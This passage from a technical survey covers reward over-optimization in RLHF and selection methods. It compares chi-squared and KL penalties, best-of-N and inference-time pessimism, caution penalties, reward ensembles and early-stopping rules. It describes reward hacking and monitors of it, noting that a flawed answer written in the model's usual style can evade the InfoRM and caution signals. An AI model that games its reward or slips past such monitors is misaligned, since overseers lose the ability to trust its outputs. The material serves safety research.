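With d features, the regret is at most of order √(d/n) times the uncertainty about the best policy's features, and no method has a better worst-case rate. As in offline RL, uncertainty about other policies doesn't affect the bound. But the bound's constant factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because annotators nearly always agree when one answer is far better, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. For nonlinear reward models, the error bound also has a term that more data doesn't remove. Nobody can compute the set of plausible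 weights directly for large neural networks, so Zhu and colleagues suggest substitutes such as CQL or a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

### The chi-squared penalty as a lower bound

The usual penalty of that kind is KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak and propose chi-squared divergence instead. They use half the chi-squared divergence, so the penalty is β(C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's coverage and β sets the strength.

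This penalty has the effect of a lower confidence bound on a whole policy. By the change-of-measure inequality, the proxy overrates a policy by at most √(Cε²) on average, where ε² is the mean squared error on the reference distribution. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so for any β > 0,

√(Cε²) ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Therefore

(proxy value) − βC/2 ≤ (true value) + ε²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every policy. Apart from that constant, the penalized proxy is a lower bound on true value, and maximizing it is pessimism. Comparing the chosen policy with any other policy of coverage C* then gives

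regret ≤ √(C*ε²) + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β).

The middle term is the regret added by too strong a penalty, and the last is the regret added by too weak a one. Setting β = ε/√C* balances them and gives 2√(C*ε²), which is within a factor of eight of the coverage lower bound. A designer who doesn't know C* can set β = ε, but the regret bound then grows in proportion to C* instead of √C*. According to the 2024 paper, it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

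KL divergence can't take the place of C in this argument, because a small KL doesn't guarantee a small average error. The difference also shows in the policies. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by

max(0, score − λ)/β,

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the chi-squared multiplier never exceeds 21, while the KL multiplier can reach e^20, or about 485 million.

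Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a safe answer is worth 0.5 and has probability 1/2 under the reference distribution. Two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining answers. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted reward model may then swap their values. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the KL policy gives the worthless rare answer 69 percent of the time, while the chi-squared policy gives it 0.06 percent of the time.

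The KL policy does much better at β = 0.1, where its regret compared with the safe answer is only 0.011, against 0.0002 for chi-squared. This example therefore shows only that KL is sensitive to its setting. For the stronger claim that it fails at every setting, Huang and colleagues rely on a more elaborate construction.

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) is a training method that makes a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a policy is optimal for a reward under a KL penalty with weight β, that reward equals β log z plus a constant for each prompt, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference probability. DPO therefore puts β log z into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward and fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

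χPO replaces log z with z + log z. The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty. The second comes from an added KL penalty, which keeps all probabilities above zero. Without it, every answer below the cutoff would have probability zero, and the policy would no longer reveal their different rewards.

With n comparisons, the regret of χPO is at most of order √(C*/n), times a factor that includes e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R. e^(2R) is about 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry annotators and a set of candidate policies that includes the ideal regularized one. Under these conditions the error vanishes with enough data, so the theorem doesn't cover a flaw that fools every annotator.

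### The two costs of best-of-N

In best-of-N, the number of draws determines both how thoroughly the program searches and how far the result can stray from the reference distribution. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues separate the two effects. For rewards between 0 and R and large enough N, the regret is at most of order

R × C* log(R/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

The second term follows from the change-of-measure inequality, since best-of-N has coverage of at most N. For the first term, suppose that we go through the N draws and accept each with probability proportional to π*/π₀, the ratio between the comparison policy and the reference distribution. The first accepted draw has exactly the distribution of an answer from π*, and best-of-N's answer scores at least as high on the proxy. Best-of-N can therefore lose proxy score relative to π* only if we accept none of the draws.

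If the ratio π*/π₀ never exceeds K, the program can accept each draw with probability 1/K on average, so the chance of accepting none is at most exp(−N/K). If only the average coverage C* is limited, the ratio may be enormous for some answers, and N draws are unlikely to contain them. Such answers can make up a share of π* of order C* log(R/ε)/N, which is why the first term falls so slowly.

Ignoring logarithms and taking R = 1, the best N is of order (C*/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order (C*ε²)^(1/3). Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 reduces this bound by a factor of 100, whereas the chi-squared bound falls by a factor of 1,000. The slower rate is a limitation of best-of-N itself, since Huang and colleagues show that for every N there are problems with modest coverage in which its regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. When the ratio is at most K, however, an N of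 order K log(R/ε) gives a regret of order √(Kε² log(R/ε)), which is nearly the best possible.

In the three-answer example, ε is 0.1, and a policy that always gives the good answer has both a ratio and a coverage of 11.1. The argument above gives the bound exp(−N/11.1) + 0.1√11.1 + 0.1√N, which is smallest at N = 24. Best-of-24 has a true value of 0.605, close to the 0.626 of best-of-14. A designer who knew ε and the ratio could therefore have chosen a reasonable N without knowing any true values. The bound is useless as a guarantee here, because it comes to 0.94 and no policy can have a regret above 0.8.

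### Separating the search from the penalty

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty without any training. Given N and β, it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the language model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ)/β over these answers is 1.
3. Draw up to N new answers, one at a time. Accept each with probability max(0, score − λ)/(R − λ), and return the first one accepted.
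4. If none passes, return one more draw as it is.

The result is approximately a sample from the best policy under the chi-squared penalty. For N of order R/β or more, up to a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most of order

√(C*ε²) + βC* + ε²/β,

which has the same three terms as before. N doesn't appear in this bound. In best-of-N, more draws produce a different and more extreme policy. Here β alone determines the target policy, and more draws only bring the output closer to it. The true value can still fall as N grows, if the method happened to do better than its target with few draws. But it can't fall below the floor that the bound sets.

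The pessimistic method needs on the order of 1/ε draws to achieve the best regret bound, more than the order ε^(−2/3) that best-of-N needs at its best setting. Huang and colleagues prove that any method restricted to sampling and scoring answers needs at least order 1/ε draws to achieve the optimal rate. Sampling from a KL-penalized policy in the same way could take a number of draws exponential in R/β.

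In the three-answer example, the best chi-squared penalty is β = 0.032, which puts the cutoff at 0.5, just high enough to exclude ordinary answers. The resulting policy is the same one CQL finds at α = 0.016, and its true value is 0.675. Step 3 accepts about one draw in 16. With 10,000 draws, best-of-N almost always returns a flawed answer, while the true value of InferenceTimePessimism stays near 0.675.

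The formula β = ε/√C* gives β = 0.030, which achieves a true value of 0.672. This setting is nearly the best, although the theory guarantees only 0.13. The best KL penalty, with β of about 0.21, achieves only 0.542, hardly better than the 0.522 of an unoptimized answer.

Quantilization does best (0.72), followed by the chi-squared penalty, best-of-N and the KL penalty. This ranking is specific to this example, in which the flawed answer scores well above the good one and exponential weights magnify the gap. If the flawed answer is worth −20, the four rules tie, because any optimization then does harm.

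Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school math problems where the true reward is whether the final answer is right. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw, with N = 8,192. OASST is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO-RM is a larger one.

| Language model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimistic |
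|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N makes every language model worse than it was before optimization, and the pessimistic method avoids this. With the stronger one, best-of-N does better in all four cases, by a wide margin for Mistral-7B. The comparison favors the pessimistic method, because the team chose the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. When N is tuned as well, the two perform about equally. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the grading. If every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy picks evenly among the right ones, its largest ratio equals its coverage, and best-of-N is close to optimal. They expect the pessimistic method to have a larger advantage under finer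 grading, such as whether each proof is correct, but leave that test to later work.

### Penalizing single answers

Chi-squared penalties, KL penalties, quantilization and best-of-N all treat any two answers with the same score alike, however strange one of them looks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones, so they apply the penalty to each answer separately.

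Yu and colleagues propose a method called caution, which reverses an RL exploration technique that rewards a program for reaching states a second network predicts badly. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its internal features, before it computes a score. The researchers train a small network to predict these features on ordinary answers from the language model, which requires prompts but no human labels. The predictions are accurate for answers like those in training and poor for unfamiliar ones. Caution subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's reward and returns the answer with the highest result.

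The team trained the predictor on GSM8K problems only. They then used it to select answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the reward model, on separate GSM8K problems and on two harder sets, MATH-500 (math problems) and BBH-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
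| Reward | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

At N = 512, caution raises accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. Accuracy with caution is also higher than best-of-N's at any N, so the benefit goes beyond preventing the decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as rising steadily with N, but their figures show that it still falls 1.5 points from its peak.

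On the two harder sets, the penalty alone beats the penalty combined with the reward model, so a designer would have done better to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar-looking answer. Formatting may explain part of this. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first.

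Accuracy depends heavily on which features the network predicts. When the team used the features of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the reward model's features. The larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well and so were worse at detecting those answers.

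The accompanying theorem makes the strong assumptions that answers are normally distributed vectors and rewards are linear. It also assumes that the reward model is exactly right in some directions and may be arbitrarily wrong in the others, which have no effect on the true reward. Penalizing movement in those other directions therefore doesn't lower the true reward. Under these and some further conditions, caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N), and its regret shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the best achievable reward. But best-of-N doesn't over-optimize either when errors are normally distributed, so the theorem shows only that caution gains more from extra draws and doesn't describe the rise and fall in the experiments.

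In the three-answer example, caution could achieve nearly 0.8, more than any rule that uses scores alone. This requires the flawed answer to look unfamiliar enough to lose its 0.2 lead over the good one, and the good answer to look familiar enough to stay ahead of the ordinary one. If the flawed answer's fabrication is written in the model's usual style, the penalty is small and that answer still wins. Whether caution or a chi-squared penalty works better depends on where the errors are, and the main results do not compare caution with InferenceTimePessimism.

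### Ensembles of reward models

An older way to find doubtful answers is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this helps, and Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Yu and colleagues add that a good reward model costs about as much to train as a language model, so most organizations train only one for each domain.

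Some over-optimization remains because the reward models share errors. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the expected variance of the scores within the ensemble is only σ²(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.9, the typical disagreement between models is about 0.32σ, so using it to estimate the size of the error gives an underestimate by a factor of about three, however many models there are.

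In the three-answer example, reward models trained on labels from the same fooled annotators would agree on the flawed answer's high score, so the penalty would be zero. An ensemble helps if the high score comes from how one model happens to extrapolate, because the others are likely to score the answer lower.

### When no available reward model is right

The guarantees for χPO and for pessimistic weights assume that some candidate reward model matches the true reward, at least up to a constant for each prompt. If none does, the set of candidates is misspecified, and ε levels off above zero no matter how much data annotators supply. The coverage lower bound of ¼√(Cε²) then applies to any method that relies on the reward model alone. Recent work looks for less harmful kinds of misspecification.

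*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally. Suppose annotators' numerical ratings are more generous on easy questions, which also tend to get short answers. A simple reward model that can't represent difficulty may then score short answers higher. The paper compares fitting the ratings themselves with fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt, where the generosity cancels out.

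For a finite set of candidate models, their error bound for fitting the ratings contains twice the misspecification error, a term that doesn't shrink with more data and is absent from the bound for fitting differences. They also report a case in which fitting the ratings fails, while the regret from fitting differences falls as one over the square root of the number of ratings. For linear models, neither method is always better, because taking differences removes bias but can increase the variance of the estimates. Taking differences also doesn't help with the flawed answer in the running example, because the other answers to the same prompt don't share its error.

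In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow errors that differ between answers while the program keeps receiving new feedback. They prove upper bounds on regret that include an explicit term for misspecification. They measure regret against the best KL-penalized policy, so it leaves out any loss caused by the KL penalty itself.

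The designer also has to know the size of the misspecification in advance, because the algorithm uses it as an input. Hong and colleagues measure it as the best available reward model's largest error on any prompt and answer. If the proxy in the three-answer example is the best one available, that error is 1, the full range of the scores, although the average error is only 0.01.

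## Early stopping along the optimization path

Quantilizers and pessimistic penalties change how a program chooses or what it maximizes. A designer can instead optimize the proxy in the ordinary way and stop partway. The proxy score doesn't show when to stop, because it rises the whole time. One option is to set a limit on the proxy's error before training and calculate the stopping point from it. This requires no true values during the run, but the protection fails if the limit is wrong. The designer can also decide when to stop using a measurement taken during the run, such as a batch of human labels or a falling benchmark score, but that measurement must be more trustworthy than the proxy.

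### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation of why true reward rises and then falls. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then

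J(π) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a),

where η(s, a) is the frequency and R(s, a) the reward for taking action a in state s.

Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never randomize. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point farthest in that direction. The frequencies must satisfy constraints, such as adding up to a fixed total, so only the part of the reward that lies within the polytope's own space affects the ranking of policies. Lengths and angles of rewards below refer to that part. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order.

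Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a path close to steepest ascent. Starting inside the polytope, such a path first runs straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, the true reward rises too. Eventually some frequency falls to zero, and the path hits a face of the polytope. The path then turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The path may turn again at each later face. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimization continues.

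A milder version of the three-answer example shows the turn. For a single decision, the occupancy measure is the probability of each answer, and the polytope is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Suppose the flawed answer is worth 0.7 instead of 0, so it is still overrated. The proxy and the true reward are then 42.5° apart. Steepest ascent from the reference distribution first takes probability from the ordinary answer until it has none left, then shifts probability from the good answer to the flawed one.

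| Point on the path | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.532 | 0.529 |
| Turn | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.960 | 0.720 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 |

### A stopping rule for a known angle

Suppose the designer knows only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

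(proxy gain in the step) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward).

Anyone implementing the rule should take the inequality from the paper's corollary, because the printed pseudocode has it the wrong way round.

A step lowers the true reward if it points more than 90° away from the true reward's direction. If the step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the least favorable true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, at an angle φ + θ from the step. The step can therefore lower the true reward exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The proxy gain per unit of distance is the proxy's length times cos φ, and substituting this into the inequality proves the rule.

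In the milder example, the threshold is 0.24, which is the proxy's length (0.356) multiplied by sin 42.5° (0.676). The proxy gains 0.356 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.141 after it, so the rule stops at the turn, where true value peaks.

No step up to the stopping point lowers any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, every step beyond that point lowers at least one of these rewards. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the stopping point has the highest worst-case value of any policy on the path. For steepest ascent, this conclusion is correct if the rule stops at the first turn. If the rule stops at a later turn, the conclusion can be slightly wrong, because the reward that starts to fall need not be the one that had gained least. For example, with four equally common answers, proxy scores of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1,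 and a θ of 10°, the rule stops at a 40:60 mixture of the top two answers. That mixture guarantees a gain of 0.260 over the start, but a 35:65 mixture would guarantee 0.261.

The guarantee also covers only policies on the path. In the milder example, always giving the good answer is worth 0.8, and no stopping point reaches that. Finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies requires a different objective.

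The theorem behind the rule is stated for angles up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°. In the original three-answer example, where the flawed answer is worth nothing, the angle is 122°. Its sine is 0.85, so a designer following the formula would complete the first leg, along which true value drops from 0.522 to 0.162. Above 90°, no step is safe for every possible true reward, so the designer shouldn't optimize at all.

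Yet best-of-14 does improve on the reference distribution in that example. The angle does not depend on how common each answer is. Steepest ascent adds seven times as much probability to the flawed answer as to the good one, whereas best-of-N at first adds mostly good answers because they are nine times as common as flawed ones. Accuracy on reference data therefore does not establish that θ is small, since a proxy can have an average error of 0.01 on the reference distribution and still point in the wrong direction by this measure.

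### What stopping early costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments: grids, a grid with a cliff to avoid, trees, and random environments of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They trained policies against each proxy at increasing optimization pressure, which they applied by gradually reducing the randomness of the policy's choices in two different ways.

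True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points. As expected from the geometry, the fall tended to be larger and start earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states made no significant difference.

With the stopping rule, true reward never fell. The cost was high, however. Compared with full optimization, the rule lost the following share of true reward on average:

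| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

(The ranges cover the two training methods. The figures leave out 320 data points for which the program failed numerically.)

Over all the runs, the mean loss was about 26 percent, and losses were smaller when the angle was small. Most proxies in the experiment were safe to optimize fully, and on those the rule could only reduce the true reward. It often did so even when full optimization would have caused a fall. A line fitted to the runs with a fall puts the break-even point at a fall of about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. For smaller falls, full optimization left more true reward on average than stopping did, although individual runs varied widely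 around the line. The rule therefore suits cases where any decline would be unacceptable, but someone who only wants a high average would often do better to ignore it.

If θ is too large, the rule still prevents a fall in true value but stops too soon. In the milder example, stopping at the turn would give up 0.04 of true value if the proxy were exactly right. If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection. In the same example, any setting below 23.4° lets the path run to the end. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result can then be as bad as with ordinary optimization.

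The experimenters could calculate the angle because they knew the true reward, but a designer would have to estimate it, for instance by having experts evaluate a sample of behavior. The rule also requires the distance between successive policies' occupancy measures. A program can estimate these measures from trial runs, but the estimates may be noisy and take a lot of computation. For a language model, every partial text is a separate state, so an occupancy measure has far too many entries to write out.

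Karwowski and colleagues also describe a procedure that requests a more accurate proxy, with a smaller angle θ, when the rule would otherwise halt optimization. It then continues optimizing with the new proxy. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests if θ shrinks toward zero as requests accumulate. They did not test it in their main experiments.

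### Finding the peak from labeled samples

If a designer can obtain some true values, there is no need to assume a worst-case angle. Khalaf and colleagues define the *hacking threshold* as the setting beyond which true reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-N, the setting is the number of draws. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, locates the threshold in four steps:

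1. Collect answers from the reference distribution, each with a proxy score and a true score.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. Find the N at which ∫ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0, where r(u) is the true value of answers at rank u.
4. Round N to a whole number.

Best-of-N returns an answer of rank u with density N × u^(N−1), and the integral in step 3 is the rate at which the expected true value changes with N. The factor 1 + N log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/N), roughly the top 1/N of answers, and negative below, so increasing N moves probability from lower answers to the top ones. At the threshold, the answers that gain probability have the same weighted average true value as those that lose it. In the three-answer example, the solution is N = 14.4, which rounds to the correct 14.

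The designer can evaluate every N with one set of labels, because changing N only changes the weights on the answers. They don't have to run best-of-N and label the winners separately for each N.

The method relies on the true value having only one turning point. When the curve turns more than once, the equation has several solutions, and the program may settle on a minor peak or even a trough. A designer can guard against this by using the same labels to plot the estimated curve over the whole range of N and choosing its highest point.

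A rough estimate of the peak is good enough in the three-answer example. True value is 0.619 at N = 10 and 0.618 at N = 20, both within 0.01 of the maximum of 0.626. A designer who overestimates the share of flawed answers by a factor of two would choose N = 8 and get 0.609, and one who underestimates it by the same factor would choose N = 21 and get 0.615. A rough estimate is also enough for the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, which is a parabola in d, the square root of the KL divergence. Choosing a d that is 20 percent above or below the best value still gives 96 percent of the maximum gain.

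A sample that contains no flawed answers is a more serious problem, because the estimated true value then rises with every draw and the equation has no solution. The same happens if the source of the true scores also rates the flawed answers highly. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use as that source. HedgeTune then finds the point where those scores peak, which comes too late if they share the proxy's errors.

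The method also applies to two softer versions of best-of-N. One of them, *soft best-of-N*, draws a fixed number of answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The best λ is the one that makes true value and proxy rank uncorrelated, on average, within a batch when each answer is weighted by its chance of selection. The single-peak theorem doesn't cover this version, and Khalaf and colleagues report that simple estimates of the soft best-of-N distribution were numerically unstable.

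*Best-of-Poisson* draws 1 + N answers, where N is Poisson-distributed with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. When the reward is the proxy rank, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward, so it gives nearly the same trade-off as a KL-penalized policy without any training. In the three-answer example, the best μ is 13.6, which gives a true value of 0.622. A KL penalty on the raw scores achieved 0.542, so most of the improvement comes from replacing scores with ranks, which removes the flawed answer's large lead over the good one.

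Khalaf and colleagues tested the three methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a reward model as the true objective, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the proxies' training labels. When true reward rose and then fell, choosing the right number of draws reached the peak. Soft best-of-N with a tuned λ kept true reward near its peak as the number of draws increased. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which gives the proxy no weight.

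### Watching for unusual answers during training

Labeling new answers throughout RLHF is expensive, so in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for a warning sign that requires no new labels. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. The training objective favors numbers that predict human preferences and penalizes retaining other information about the answer.

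The warning sign is the share of current answers whose lists look unusual. Before RL begins, the program records the mean and covariance of the lists for the original model's answers. For each new answer, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the original lists varied little. If the original lists follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. The program flags an answer when a distance at least that large would have a probability below, for example, 1 percent.

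Across four language models, the flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in the runs that went wrong. Miao and colleagues used the flagged share to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model, with InfoRM only as a monitor. In GPT-4's comparisons on two datasets, the stopped model was better than one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. The description of this test doesn't include how large a rise triggered the stop, so another team couldn't reproduce the rule from it.

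The same distance can also be used as a penalty. If the reward is linear in the compressed features, subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward gives a lower confidence bound. On one set of requests for help, with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama2-7B trained with this penalty won 57 percent of comparisons against the same model trained with a KL penalty, lost 13 percent, and tied the rest.

A designer has to train InfoRM to use this signal, because unusual answers were not reliably bad ones in an ordinary reward model's internal features. GPT-4 judged which answers were reward hacking by looking for severe repetition, needless refusals and straying from the question, all of which make an answer look different from the original model's output. Like the caution penalty, the signal could miss a flawed answer written in the model's usual style. The flagged share would then stay low even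 as the policy came to give that answer every time.

### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

The most direct approach is to evaluate the model at regular intervals and stop training when it gets worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose this in *EvalStop* for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. EvalStop ends an RLHF job when the model's score on a benchmark or comparison test, separate from the reward model, falls twice in a row. It then keeps the best saved version of the model and frees the processors for other jobs.

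A program generated artificial training curves for all 200 jobs, and no language model was trained. RLHF jobs made up 80 percent of the total. In 60 percent of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then fell. In the other 40 percent, it kept rising, apart from noise. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were over-optimizing, recall is the share of over-optimizing jobs that the rule stopped, and false alarms are the share of healthy RLHF jobs that it stopped.

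| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed stop at 65% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The simulation's design largely determines this ranking. Zhang and colleagues made the training loss level off at the same stage in healthy and over-optimizing jobs, so it could hardly distinguish them. They made the evaluation score fall only in over-optimizing jobs, which is what EvalStop checks for. The results on noise are more informative. As the standard deviation of the evaluation noise increased from 0.01 to 0.12, precision fell from 100 to 81 percent and recall from 100 to 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

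Real runs can also level off, which the simulated healthy jobs never quite did. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, three successive scores will be in falling order one time in six. Over ten evaluations, the chance of at least one such sequence is 77 percent. A false alarm does little harm if the model has finished improving, but it does real damage if the plateau is temporary. Requiring more falls in a row reduces false alarms but delays the stop. In the simulation, with an evaluation after every 15 percent of the run, a rule requiring four falls in a row almost never stopped a job.

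More frequent evaluation shortens the delay. Without EvalStop, 34.5 percent of computing time was spent after a job's peak. With EvalStop, the share fell to 26.9 percent, and evaluating every 5 percent of the run reduced it to 17.6 percent. The delay doesn't affect the model the designer keeps, because the platform restores an earlier version. But restoring an earlier version doesn't undo any harm the model did if it was already in use before the score fell.

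The choice of evaluation matters more than how many drops in score a stopping rule waits for. In the rubric-reward experiments by Yang and colleagues, a rule based on the stronger judge's score could have stopped training near the peak, but one based on the training judge's score would not have stopped it.

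## Stopping in Bayesian optimization

EvalStop uses its benchmark scores only to decide when to stop. In Bayesian optimization, each measurement of the true objective also corrects the surrogate, which serves as the proxy. In the three-answer example, a program that could measure true values would use one query to find that the flawed answer is worth 0, then move on. New measurements therefore largely correct the effects of over-optimizing the surrogate, so the decision to stop depends mainly on whether another measurement is worth the resources it would use.

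### The surrogate and the loop

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings are jointly normal. The designer picks a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at settings x and x′, which is usually high when the two are close. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the program has a list y of measurements with noise variance s². The mean and variance at any setting x are then

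μ(x) = k_xᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k_x.

Here K holds the covariances between the measured settings, and k_x holds the covariances between x and each of them.

For example, a chemist expects a yield of 60 percent at any temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A noiseless measurement at 70°C gives 75 percent. If yields at 70°C and 75°C have a correlation of 0.8, the estimate for 75°C rises to 60 + 0.8 × 15 = 72 percent, and its standard deviation falls to 6 points. Both values stay the same at any temperature where the yield is uncorrelated with the yield at 70°C. The chemist then uses the acquisition function to choose the next temperature to test, often one with a high estimate or a large standard deviation.

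The measured values y don't appear in the formula for σ². With a fixed kernel, the margin of uncertainty depends only on where the program has measured, so a surprising result doesn't widen it.

### Stopping when little improvement is possible

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, stop when confidence bounds leave little room for improvement. Let the upper and lower bounds at x be μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β sets the confidence level. If the bounds hold everywhere, the regret of the best measured setting is at most

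(highest upper bound at any setting) − (highest lower bound at a measured setting).

The first term is at least the best possible value, and the second is at most the best value found. The program stops when the gap between them falls below a tolerance.

Makarova and colleagues study hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate before a model trains. The program scores each setting on validation data, and this score is a proxy for performance on new data. If the two differ by at most e at every setting and the regret in validation score is r, the true regret is at most r + 2e. Reducing r far below e therefore gains little. Makarova and colleagues set the tolerance to the estimated standard deviation of the validation score. In 10-fold cross-validation, which scores ten models on ten different parts of the data, this is about 0.46 times the standard deviation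 of the ten scores. But e must bound the error at every setting, so one standard deviation at one setting is only a rule of thumb.

They tuned random forests and XGBoost on 19 small datasets and compared each rule with a full run of 200 queries. Loss in the table is the relative increase in test error.

| Rule | Random forest: time saved | Loss | XGBoost: time saved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
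| Confidence gap | 32% | 0.4% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Confidence gap, looser tolerance | 58% | 1.3% | 22% | 0.6% |
| No improvement in 10 queries | 84% | 3.1% | 84% | 5.1% |
| No improvement in 50 queries | 50% | 1.5% | 50% | 2.1% |

The gap rule saves less time but loses less accuracy. In some runs, stopping early reduced test error because further tuning overfitted the validation data. New queries don't correct this overfitting, since each one returns another validation score.

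On a separate benchmark with a known optimum, Makarova and colleagues set the tolerance directly. With a tolerance of 0.01, all 200 runs stopped early, and 41 had a true regret above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 112 runs stopped early, and 12 of those had a true regret above it. They set the nominal failure probability at 10 percent, but they also divided the theoretical β by five, which makes the bounds less than half as wide, and fitted the surrogate only to the better half of the measurements.

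### Stopping when the result is probably good enough

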